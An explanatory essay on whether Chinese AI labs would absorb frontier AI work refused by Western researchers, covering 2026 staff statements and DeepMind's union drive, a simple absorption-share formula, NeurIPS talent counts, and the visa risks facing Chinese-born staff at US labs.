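# Would Chinese AI labs take up work that Western researchers refuse?

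## What does it mean to say that China would do the work anyway?

A handful of companies in the United States and Britain build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of their researchers think parts of the work are dangerous or wrong, and could refuse to do them. Refusal here means that researchers jointly decide not to do a stated kind of AI work, whether they decline the tasks, strike or resign. Opponents often argue that refusal would achieve nothing, or worse than nothing, because Chinese labs would do the work instead. That argument depends on facts about people, chips, motives and time, many of which can be checked.

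### Two cases from 2026

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. Its website listed 1,171 signatories, and Nolan (2026) soon reported more than 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Many are senior, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. They ask only that the US government back an international project to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (the most capable models that exist at a given time) as AI systems take over more of AI research. They turn to a government because each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote more bluntly beside his signature that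 "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

None of this is a refusal, because the signers did not promise to stop anything. As Nolan points out, they also did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". They want a way to slow down to exist in case it is needed.

Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, have come closer to an actual refusal. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union at its London office voted to seek recognition for their union. A deal that let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" prompted the vote. The result was 98% in favour, but Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that only union members voted, not the wider staff. Recognition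 would cover about 1,000 people. The union members want Google to restore an old promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaches international norms, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

The organisers have talked of "research strikes" if Google says no. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, cites The Guardian's account that staff would hold back the work most likely to improve Gemini but keep up the minor updates so that nobody would notice. That would count as refusal, but it has not happened. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British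 state body for such disputes, to trigger a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). At the start of December Steinhorn, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), still described the ballot as upcoming. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned over the military contracts, told her, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

### The objection in its supporters' words

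In September 2026, the day after Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us". He also warned that hasty regulation would mean "we will lose the race to China" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", had made a similar case in June, saying that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

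Others have argued this at more length. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win either by supplying the freely available models on which everyone else builds or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would keep America from doing either. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, were answering an older proposal, the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, but their argument is more careful. They write that some races have a finishing line, and only the order at the end counts. They think AI is more like the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which had no finishing line, so each side's position mattered at every moment. On that view even a brief Chinese lead is dangerous, because Beijing might think it had only a short time to move against Taiwan.

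Almost all of this concerns laws and moratoria, which would bind every American lab at once. A staff walkout is different, and Sacks himself distinguishes between the cases. When Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that they favoured slowing down, he told them to "go ahead" and to stop acting as if they needed permission. The best source of wording that fits employees who object to a project is *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a 2023 opinion piece in The New York Times by Alexander Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir. "Our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology, he wrote. "They will proceed." People inside the labs use a version that doesn't mention a country. The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* describes "someone else will just build it instead" as a common refrain among safety-minded developers.

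### Relocation, substitution and overtaking

People who say that China would do the work anyway may mean any of three things.

People who say China would do the work anyway may mean relocation, where a researcher leaves a lab in San Francisco and takes up the same project in Beijing. This would be odd for someone who quit on grounds of conscience, but less odd for a colleague who never objected, whose project collapsed because others did, and who has family and job offers in China. The relevant evidence is where researchers trained, where they work now, who goes back to China, and why.

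People who say that China would do the work anyway may mean substitution. Nobody moves, but Western researchers' refusal leads Chinese labs to start work that they would not otherwise have done. The labs would need a reason to want that work done. They would also need spare staff and chips, or would have to drop other work to free them.

Or they may mean overtaking, in which Chinese labs carry on as before and come to lead because the others stopped. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that Beijing has so far shown no sign of wanting to slow, and overtaking requires us to assume almost no motive beyond that.

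Johnson, Sacks and Karp are all describing overtaking, which is also what the word "anyway" implies if taken literally. If Chinese labs would do the work whatever happens in London or San Francisco, then a refusal there does not cause them to do it. The refusal changes who is ahead and how advanced the world's best model is by a given date. But much of the objection's force against an individual researcher comes from the idea of substitution, in which someone else takes up the task she refuses. The two claims therefore need separate arguments. A Chinese model could be the world's best two years after a refusal even if no researcher moves to China and no Chinese lab changes its plans.

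The DeepMind dispute illustrates the difference. The staff object to the American and Israeli armed forces using Gemini. A lab in Hangzhou is not going to take over a classified Pentagon contract, so the likely substitutes are American. Lovely asks himself whether OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the AI company xAI) wouldn't "just pick up the slack", and he recalls that Palantir took over Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract that Google gave up after staff protests. Karp's version of the China objection still remains, which is that the Chinese military will build its own systems and the American military will face them with worse tools. That may be right, but it is an argument about the military balance and doesn't depend on anyone taking over the refused work.

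### How developers make a frontier model

Whether Chinese labs can do the work that Western researchers refuse depends on the specific work, so it helps to know something about the production process.

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers make one in two stages. In pre-training, they run the network over a vast body of text and code. At each step it predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right fragment slightly more probable next time. After trillions of such steps, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else, but it is a poor assistant because it only continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into a product by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of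 its own replies. They also give it problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics or programming, and reinforce whatever led to success. Post-training produces most of what people notice about the way a model responds, and much of its skill at long tasks.

Both stages use compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. Pre-training a frontier model occupies many thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and the earlier experiments to find out what is worth doing at full scale take a large additional amount of compute. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* ranks compute as "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models" and says that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. Anthropic is not neutral, since it wants democracies to keep that lead, but few people in the field would rank compute low.

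A finished model is a file of weights. Some companies keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Hajdari compares a closed model to a restaurant dish and an open one to a printed recipe. Chinese companies have tended to publish their weights. According to Leavy, people downloaded the Chinese model family Qwen three billion times in six months. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it planned to release the weights within days, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Open weights matter for refusal because researchers who decline to build the next model still cannot withdraw one that other people have already downloaded.

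The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Britain is involved mainly through Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax and two much larger technology groups, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok).

### What absorption requires, and how to put a number on it

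Absorption is the general term for Chinese labs doing the refused work, or work with the same effect, as the objectors predict. It has five requirements.

- Skilled people, above all the fairly small number who have run large training projects before.
- Methods, and access to the outputs of stronger models, since a lab can train its own model on them (the technique is called distillation).
- Chips, in quantity. US export controls restrict the sale of the best ones to China.
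- The wish to do this particular work. A company in Hangzhou has its own customers and its own government to please.
- Time.

A lab can sometimes make up for a shortage of one of these with more of another, as when clever methods let it use fewer chips. It could not do the work if it completely lacked any of the first four. Time is a little different, because a lab that has enough of it may acquire the rest.

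It is more useful to ask how much of the work China would do, and by when, than whether it would do the work at all. The absorption share is the fraction of the frontier progress lost to refusal that Chinese labs make up within a stated time. A share of zero means the refusal has held back the world's best models by the full amount that the refusers gave up, and a share of one means it has not held them back at all.

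A simple case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose every lab outside China stops improving its models on the same day, and measure progress in months of advance at the pace the frontier would otherwise have kept. Call the lag L: the number of months between an American model reaching a capability level and a Chinese model reaching it. Let T be the length of the period under study, in months, and let r be the speed of Chinese progress after the stop, as a fraction of the old frontier's speed. The Chinese labs start L months behind and cover r × T months of ground, so they end up r × T − L months beyond the point where the others halted. Without the refusal the frontier would have moved T months. The absorption share is therefore

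(r × T − L) / T, which is the same as r − L/T,

or zero where that comes out negative. With an invented lag of eight months, the results are these:

| Time since the stop | Chinese labs keep the old frontier's speed (r = 1) | Chinese labs go at half that speed (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 33% | 0% |
| 24 months | 67% | 17% |
| 48 months | 83% | 33% |

The percentages are not forecasts, because real capability has more than one dimension and a total stop is the extreme case. The formula is still useful for showing where people disagree. The lag dominates over a short period but hardly matters over a long one, where the share approaches r, the speed at which Chinese labs can move when nobody is ahead of them.

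It also separates the fear of a Chinese lead from the fear of what the most advanced models could do, whoever owns them. Chinese labs draw level after L/r months, which is month eight in the first column. At month nine they are ahead, but they have supplied only 11% of the progress that the refusers gave up. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether to refuse. At month eight, someone who fears a Chinese lead above all will call the refusal a disaster, while someone who fears the models' capabilities will call it a success because the world's best model is eight months less advanced than it would have been.

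### One team, one company, or every lab

The discussion so far has assumed a total stop, but no actual refusal has come close to one. The most famous departure of 2026 was that of a single researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly" (posts reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). When one person or team stops, the first candidates to take over are colleagues at the same company, though they may find it hard. Steinhorn writes that DeepMind's researchers are scarce enough for management to worry a good deal about losing them, and that the technology may change faster than a newcomer can learn it. A team that stops could therefore significantly delay its employer's work, but colleagues will still take up that work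 before anyone in China does.

If a whole company stops, its American rivals are in a position to take up its work before Chinese labs do. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Anthropic has said much the same of itself. According to a summary of its report on self-improving AI by Fudan University, in Shanghai, the company thinks a pause by one lab alone would accomplish much less than a joint one. The report says a meaningful pause would require agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. As long as its rivals are level with it,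 a single company's exit may take very little from the frontier, leaving little for Chinese labs to absorb. The main effect of an exit may be political, which the absorption share doesn't measure. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that legislators would notice if a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its own product might end the human race.

China becomes the main candidate to do the work only when the refusal covers all or nearly all of the US and UK labs. The post *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* describes how that might happen. Researchers would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers across all the frontier labs pledged the same. The pledges would take effect only once that threshold was reached, so nobody would have to stop alone.

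A refusal on that scale would leave Chinese labs the most work to take up, but they might be less able to do it if part of their speed comes from following American models. The essay *America First* raises the possibility that coordination among US labs alone could slow the frontier and still preserve the American lead. Its author admits that this is speculation and proposes to settle it by measuring what proportion of any new model from a non-US lab is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models". A high proportion would mean a low r in the formula above once the American labs had stopped.

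## Where do the world's top AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

A Chinese lab would need skilled people to take up work that Western researchers refuse. Companies rarely publish staff lists, so people who want to count AI talent by country mostly count paper authors instead. They usually use papers from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), perhaps the field's top annual meeting. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, counted NeurIPS authors for 2019 and 2022. NeurIPS reviewers accepted about a quarter of the papers submitted in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

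### The count for 2025

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China revived the project in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of those authors from first degree to current employer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of Ma's article for The Washington Post, gives the exact number as 10,280. According to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026), the career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, and researchers enter their own. AI coding tools helped process the data, and people checked the results.

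Of these researchers, 57% took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. The study uses first degree as a stand-in for nationality, so it counts the 57% as Chinese-origin. The gap is much smaller by workplace, with 41% of the sample in China and 34% in the United States. Three years earlier, in 2022, the United States led by 46% to 27%.

The main reason is that 69% of Chinese-origin researchers now work in China, up from 57% in 2022. The equivalent figure is 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe. These percentages imply that about 97% of the sample's researchers in China took their first degree in China, while only about a third of those in the United States took theirs in the United States.

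Ma and Yang also give the United States a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025, and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures almost certainly cover every move since university, including some made decades ago, rather than one year's migration. We can check this with the published percentages by subtracting the number of people in the sample who took their first degree in a country from the number who work there. The result is a gain of about 2,180 for the United States and a loss of about 1,690 for China, which matches the study's figures to within rounding. The totals also cover only the 40% of authors whom Ma and Yang traced.

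The study's ratio of "30 : 1" is even easier to misread. For every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China in 2025, there were 30 with a Chinese first degree who worked in the United States. The ratio counts people by where they were that year, so it doesn't show how many moved in 2025 or how many Chinese researchers went home. But Carnegie's page describes it as a balance of "talent flows", and the summary of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a republished New York Times story, has one researcher making "the opposite journey" for every 30. A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that 30 Chinese researchers move to America each year for every American who moves to China. The ratio also partly reflects the size of the two groups. The sample has more than four Chinese-origin researchers for each US-origin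 one, so the ratio would exceed four to one even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country.

Ma and Yang may be reading too much into the ratio's fall from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1, which they treat as a sign that the imbalance has shrunk. The 2022 sample had 867 authors, of whom about 400 worked in the United States. The news site KrASIA reports that 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations that year had graduated from Chinese universities, or roughly 150 people. If Carnegie used that sample, a ratio of 46 to 1 means there were about three US-origin researchers in all of China, and one more would have lowered the ratio to about 38 to 1.

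### How the shares have changed since 2019

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results of the first edition, which Matt Sheehan helped write. The table shows them alongside the later results, using Carnegie's figures for the 2022 shares.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
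| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The word "working" is loose here, since the 2019 figures include people who were still studying.

Published figures for 2022 differ slightly. Sheehan and Zhuang put 42% of that year's authors in the United States and 28% in China, and The New York Times' *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* (2024) also gives about 42% for the United States. If we start from 46%, the American share has fallen by 12 points since 2022, but if we start from 42%, it has fallen by only 8, barely more than the 7-point margin of error MacroPolo gave for its sample. China's rise of 13 or 14 points is well outside that margin.

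Although the American share fell, the number of authors working in the United States grew because NeurIPS itself grew so much. The conference accepted about 2,700 papers in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. Rough estimates scaled up from the samples suggest that the number of authors working in the United States rose from somewhat under 6,000 to nearly 8,800, while the number in China rose much faster, from about 3,500 to 10,400.

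Ma attributes the shift to both the pull of China's "formidable" AI industry, which includes companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the push of American visa rules, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Those rules have been tighter since a 2020 presidential proclamation barred some Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. The size of China's education system also matters. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网.

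The change probably comes more from young researchers staying in China than from a mass return from America. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked or studied at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions six years later. That is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about researchers moving to China, although Western researchers had not refused work in a way that might have prompted this group to move.

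Chinese researchers made up a smaller share of the most select authors than of the wider sample, at least in 2022. MacroPolo looked separately at the 955 authors whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation that year, roughly the top 2% of submissions. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that 26% of this group were Chinese and 28% were American. In the wider sample, close to half were of Chinese origin. This difference matters for refusal because training a frontier model depends on fairly few people. It may have disappeared since 2022, as the Chinese share of the top group had already risen from a tenth in 2019.

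### Other counts

The Economist also analysed NeurIPS authors and found a similar pattern, with a slightly smaller Chinese share. According to 凤凰网, it found that 51% of the 2025 authors started out in China, compared with Carnegie's 57%. Nine of the ten universities that had produced the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua University in Beijing alone accounted for 4% of authors, compared with 1% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American university. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which draws on the same analysis, reports that around 37% of top researchers are now based in China, compared with Carnegie's 41%. Carnegie's sample may lean slightly towards China if people there are more likely to fill in their full histories on OpenReview, but a difference of four to six points changes the overall pattern little.

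In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) looked at the institutions behind every accepted paper instead of a sample. They name Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the hubs that increasingly shape the research.

Broader headcounts vary so much that they are hard to use. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the research-data company Digital Science counted 30,000 active AI researchers in China from their publications. The company's newer figures are 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States. *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts the number of AI authors and inventors in the United States at 220,520, almost sixteen times Digital Science's US figure. Stanford's data come from a company called Zeki, which uses much looser criteria and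 also counts people who release models or datasets.

The Stanford chapter also states that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. This doesn't contradict Carnegie, because Zeki's data leave out China. MacroPolo explained that it chose a single selective conference because studies that rely on citations tend to give China a substantially larger share, especially when they cover very many papers and set a low bar for citations. A count of everyone who publishes on AI is therefore weak evidence about who could build a frontier model.

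### Where Britain fits

Britain accounts for a small share of these researchers. China and the United States together employ about three quarters of Carnegie's sample, and the remaining quarter is spread across Britain, the rest of Europe, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Japan and all other countries. The University of Oxford dropped out of Carnegie's ranking of top institutions between 2022 and 2025. No British university is among the ten that produced the most NeurIPS authors, according to The Economist.

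Stanford's wider count includes 34,370 AI authors and inventors in Britain, fewer than in the United States, India or Germany. Just over half of them hold doctorates, the highest proportion of any country in the data. Digital Science describes British AI research as "small but globally impactful" because its papers get a lot of attention relative to their number. It also says China is Britain's strongest research partner.

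None of these figures reflects Google DeepMind very well. Stanford's chapter credits Britain with only one "notable" AI model in 2025. It uses a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which selects models for technical advances, historical importance or citations. The chapter also counts DeepMind's work as Google's when it ranks organisations, and something similar may be lowering Britain's total. A national headcount is therefore a poor guide to how much a refusal in Britain would matter.

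### Conference authors are not lab staff

The most serious weakness of the NeurIPS counts is that they measure published research, while the objection concerns the people who build frontier models. Universities write many of the papers but build few of the models. Peking University and Tsinghua now lead Carnegie's ranking of institutions, which Google led in 2022. But companies made 87 of the notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI made 19 and Anthropic made 7, while Peking University is not among the 20 organisations that Stanford lists. Many of the authors are also still students. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are in education, compared with about 30% in the West.

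American labs have also become more secretive. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training data or how long training took for several of their largest models. Researchers who stop publishing because their employer has grown cautious drop out of the NeurIPS count even if they still work in the United States, so some of the fall in the American share since 2022 could reflect less publishing rather than researchers leaving. China's lead over the United States in Carnegie's sample comes to about 1,640 people when scaled up to the whole conference. The big American labs could plausibly employ that many researchers between them who could get a paper into NeurIPS but don't try. Chinese companies also have researchers who don't publish, so the true balance is uncertain, but the count probably understates America's strength.

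First degrees are an imperfect guide to nationality. Kaiming He, co-author of what Nature found to be this century's most cited paper, took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong, and did his best-known work at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind. Carnegie counts him as Chinese-origin whatever passport he holds. A Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American-origin, and if she later takes a job in Shanghai, she is counted in the "1" of the 30-to-1 ratio. That group is so small that a few such people could make up a good part of it.

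The workplace figures have a similar problem because they are based on where each person worked, which MacroPolo recorded separately from the employer's headquarters. A researcher at the American office of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, counted as working in the United States. Someone at Microsoft's Beijing lab counted as working in China but added nothing directly to a Chinese company's capacity. MacroPolo also counted Hong Kong as part of China.

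Recent changes in migration have barely had time to affect these shares, which describe where people were in 2025 after careers of very different lengths. Even a complete halt to new arrivals would reduce the number of Chinese-origin researchers in America only slowly. Among people already working in the United States, the proportion with a Chinese first degree rose by four points between 2022 and 2025. But net movement of AI authors and inventors into the country fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, both twelve-month averages, according to Stanford's data, which again leave out China. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. If these trends continue, the next edition of the study will probably show a larger share of top researchers in China, whether or not Western researchers refuse work.

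### What the numbers imply for substitution

China has many able AI researchers. About 10,400 NeurIPS 2025 authors worked there, and strikes or resignations by Western researchers would not remove any of them. Chinese labs also don't need the researchers who refuse work in the West to come and help. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

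Chinese labs would struggle to recruit many non-Chinese researchers who refuse work at Western labs. China has offered foreign scientists a special visa and generous grants for two years, yet about 97% of the top researchers working there earned their first degree in China. Moving to China is a realistic option mainly for Chinese-origin researchers in American labs.

It is less clear that this pool makes substitution likely. A Western refusal adds no researchers to it, and those 10,400 authors already have jobs or doctorates to finish. A large pool makes it easier to move people onto a refused project, but it doesn't give labs a reason to. The numbers fit overtaking better, since that doesn't require moving people between projects.

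There is also some reason to doubt that China's labs are short of talented people in general. In 2025 the country had more top researchers than the United States by Carnegie's measure, but Epoch AI's list had 30 notable Chinese models and 50 American ones. A later version has 35 and 59. If a larger pool of researchers has not yet put Chinese labs ahead, something else is probably holding them back, perhaps a shortage of chips or of people with experience of very large training runs. In that case a few hundred extra researchers would not speed them up much. The size of the pool matters more over several years, because able graduates can gain that experience if their lab has the chips for it.

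## What would refusal mean for Chinese-born staff at US labs?

American labs employ many of the people who could most easily move to China. Their importance depends on how much frontier work they do and what they would lose by refusing it. Those without permanent residence could lose the right to live in the United States.

### How many there are

The counts for individual labs come from leaks, credits and founders' biographies. Some count birthplace, while others count degrees or ancestry.

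The most often cited figures are about Meta. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it, all immigrants. Metz and Tan, in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, report that seven were born in China, according to a memo The New York Times had seen. An opinion piece on Magzter adds Ruoming Pang, whom Meta hired from Apple soon afterwards, and says eight of the 12 graduated from universities in mainland China. These are good sources, but they cover only a dozen star researchers whom Zuckerberg chose himself.

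A longer list of 44 people appeared on X that July, with the claim that half were "from China". Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reproduces the post. This is much weaker evidence, because the list was leaked and "from China" could refer to birthplace, citizenship or a degree.

In March 2026, The Economist used a clearer criterion, and found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The share among researchers is probably higher, because the 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff. If a third of the contributors were in those roles and none of them had a Chinese degree, the share among the rest would be about 22%. The count also misses anyone who left China before university.

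*Behind the U.S.-China AI Race* (Zhang, 2025) reports that five of xAI's 12 founders were of Chinese descent. This is the least useful figure here, because people of Chinese descent may not have been born in China, Zhang mentions Chinese degrees for only two of the five, and a list of founders is a poor guide to who works at a company years later.

A reasonable guess is that Chinese-born researchers make up a quarter to a third of research staff at a typical American lab. According to The Economist, about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and as many earned theirs in the US. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who tracks these researchers, told Nikkei Asia that they do a quarter to a third of US AI research, in an article that KrASIA republished.

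These counts do not separate visa holders from permanent residents and citizens, though immigration status matters more for refusal than birthplace. A Tsinghua graduate who became an American citizen in 2015 risks her job by refusing, like any other American. Recent hires are probably the most likely to hold visas, since nearly half of new US PhDs in fields relevant to AI are not US citizens, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

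### How a work visa ties residence to a job

An employer must petition US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to hire someone on an H-1B visa. Approval lets the worker do a particular job for that employer, normally for three years at a time and six in total. The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", also requires a petition.

If the job ends, the worker can usually stay for up to 60 days, or until her authorised stay runs out if that comes sooner. The National Law Review's *USCIS Clarifies Start Date Maximum 60-Day Grace Period Following Termination* explains that this applies whether she was dismissed or resigned. The period starts the day after employment ends, usually the day after the last day of pay. It is discretionary, and according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*, officials decide whether it applied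 only when they rule on her next application. She therefore has to rely on the grace period without knowing whether it will be granted.

USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025), a page the agency has since archived, lists four ways a worker who loses her job can stay longer. She can find a new employer to file a petition for her, apply to change to another kind of visa, apply for permanent residence if she is eligible, or ask for a work permit based on "compelling circumstances". If she takes one of these steps in time, her authorised stay can run past the 60-day grace period.

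A proposed rule to abolish the grace period cleared White House review on 27 August 2026, which left the Department of Homeland Security free to publish it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DHS Moves Closer to Eliminating the 60-Day Grace Period for H-1B Workers*. Without the grace period, a visa holder would need to have her next job or application ready before any refusal that might get her dismissed.

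On paper, striking is less risky than resigning because a striker still has a job. Under long-standing federal regulations, joining a strike does not by itself put a worker on an H visa out of status, although it doesn't extend her visa either. If the lab then dismissed her, the 60-day limit would still apply. American labour law protects strikes over pay and conditions much more clearly than strikes over what a customer does with the product, so a walkout over a Pentagon contract could be riskier than one over working hours.

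Permanent residence would free her from depending on an employer, but people born in China often wait years for it. The law caps the share of employment-based green cards available to people born in any one country, and demand from people born in mainland China exceeds the cap in the main categories. Because the cap normally goes by birthplace, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen usually waits in the same queue. The employer usually sponsors this application too. Once the government approves the employer's petition, she can generally keep her place in the queue when she changes jobs, but if she loses her job before then, she may have to start again.

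The $100,000 H-1B fee probably matters less than any of this to someone who refuses, though it has had more publicity. President Trump ordered it in September 2025. According to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, it applies only to people seeking a visa or entry based on a petition filed after 21 September that year. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) adds that renewals and people already in the country on student visas are exempt.

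The government can't currently collect the fee, either. Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reports that a federal judge struck it down in June as a tax that Congress never authorised, and that an appeals court refused in July to put the ruling on hold. Trump extended the order for another year in September while the appeal continued, and he wants to make a fee of at least $100,000 permanent. If the courts revive the fee, an employer might have to pay it to bring back a researcher who had lost her job and gone to Beijing, which would make a move to China harder to reverse.

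### Suspicion

Chinese-born staff also face suspicion about their loyalties, partly because of real cases. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Other cases have collapsed. Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 on charges of hiding links to China, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later.

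Metz and Tan say that fears of Chinese nationals stealing company secrets "are not unfounded", and give the example of a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. They do not say that the hacker was Chinese or worked at OpenAI, so the example shows that labs have secrets worth stealing but isn't evidence against their Chinese employees. Sheehan says nobody can know how many people are spying, but he finds it very hard to imagine that the losses could match what Chinese researchers contribute. A handful of convictions is no reason to suspect a particular colleague because of where she was born.

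Some restrictions do depend on nationality. Under US export rules, showing certain controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so an employer may need a licence before a Chinese citizen can work with it. Permanent residents are exempt. Universities are under pressure too. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew more than 100 offers to graduate students, mostly Chinese, when lawmakers asked about its researchers' links with Chinese institutions. It also found that some Chinese researchers at AI meetings in America feel they have to explain that they aren't corporate spies. Others told Metz and Tan they were wary of travelling abroad in case officials didn't let them back in.

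All this could make refusal harder for Chinese staff. If an American engineer declines to work on a military contract, her manager will probably assume she is acting on conscience. A Chinese engineer who does the same might reasonably worry that people will question her loyalty, especially if she is waiting for a green card.

### Where someone could go after losing the job

The easiest move is to another American lab. An H-1B worker can generally start a new job as soon as the new employer files its petition, without waiting for approval, and labs hire from each other all the time. According to the leaked Meta list, 40% of the team came from OpenAI and 20% from Google DeepMind. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," he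 wrote. He had not refused a project, but he did leave on a point of principle, and he stayed in the American industry. (Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, and it is easy to confuse the two.)

Moving to a rival works only if the objection is to one company or project. A researcher who thinks nobody should build more capable models would face the same problem at the next lab. She might prefer a university, which can file an H-1B petition at any time of year because it is exempt from the annual cap. However, she would have far less compute and lower pay. Her own start-up could also sponsor her, but she would have to found it and have it ready to file within the 60 days, which would be difficult. She could also go to a third country, as three of the 100 researchers in Sheehan's follow-up had done by 2025.

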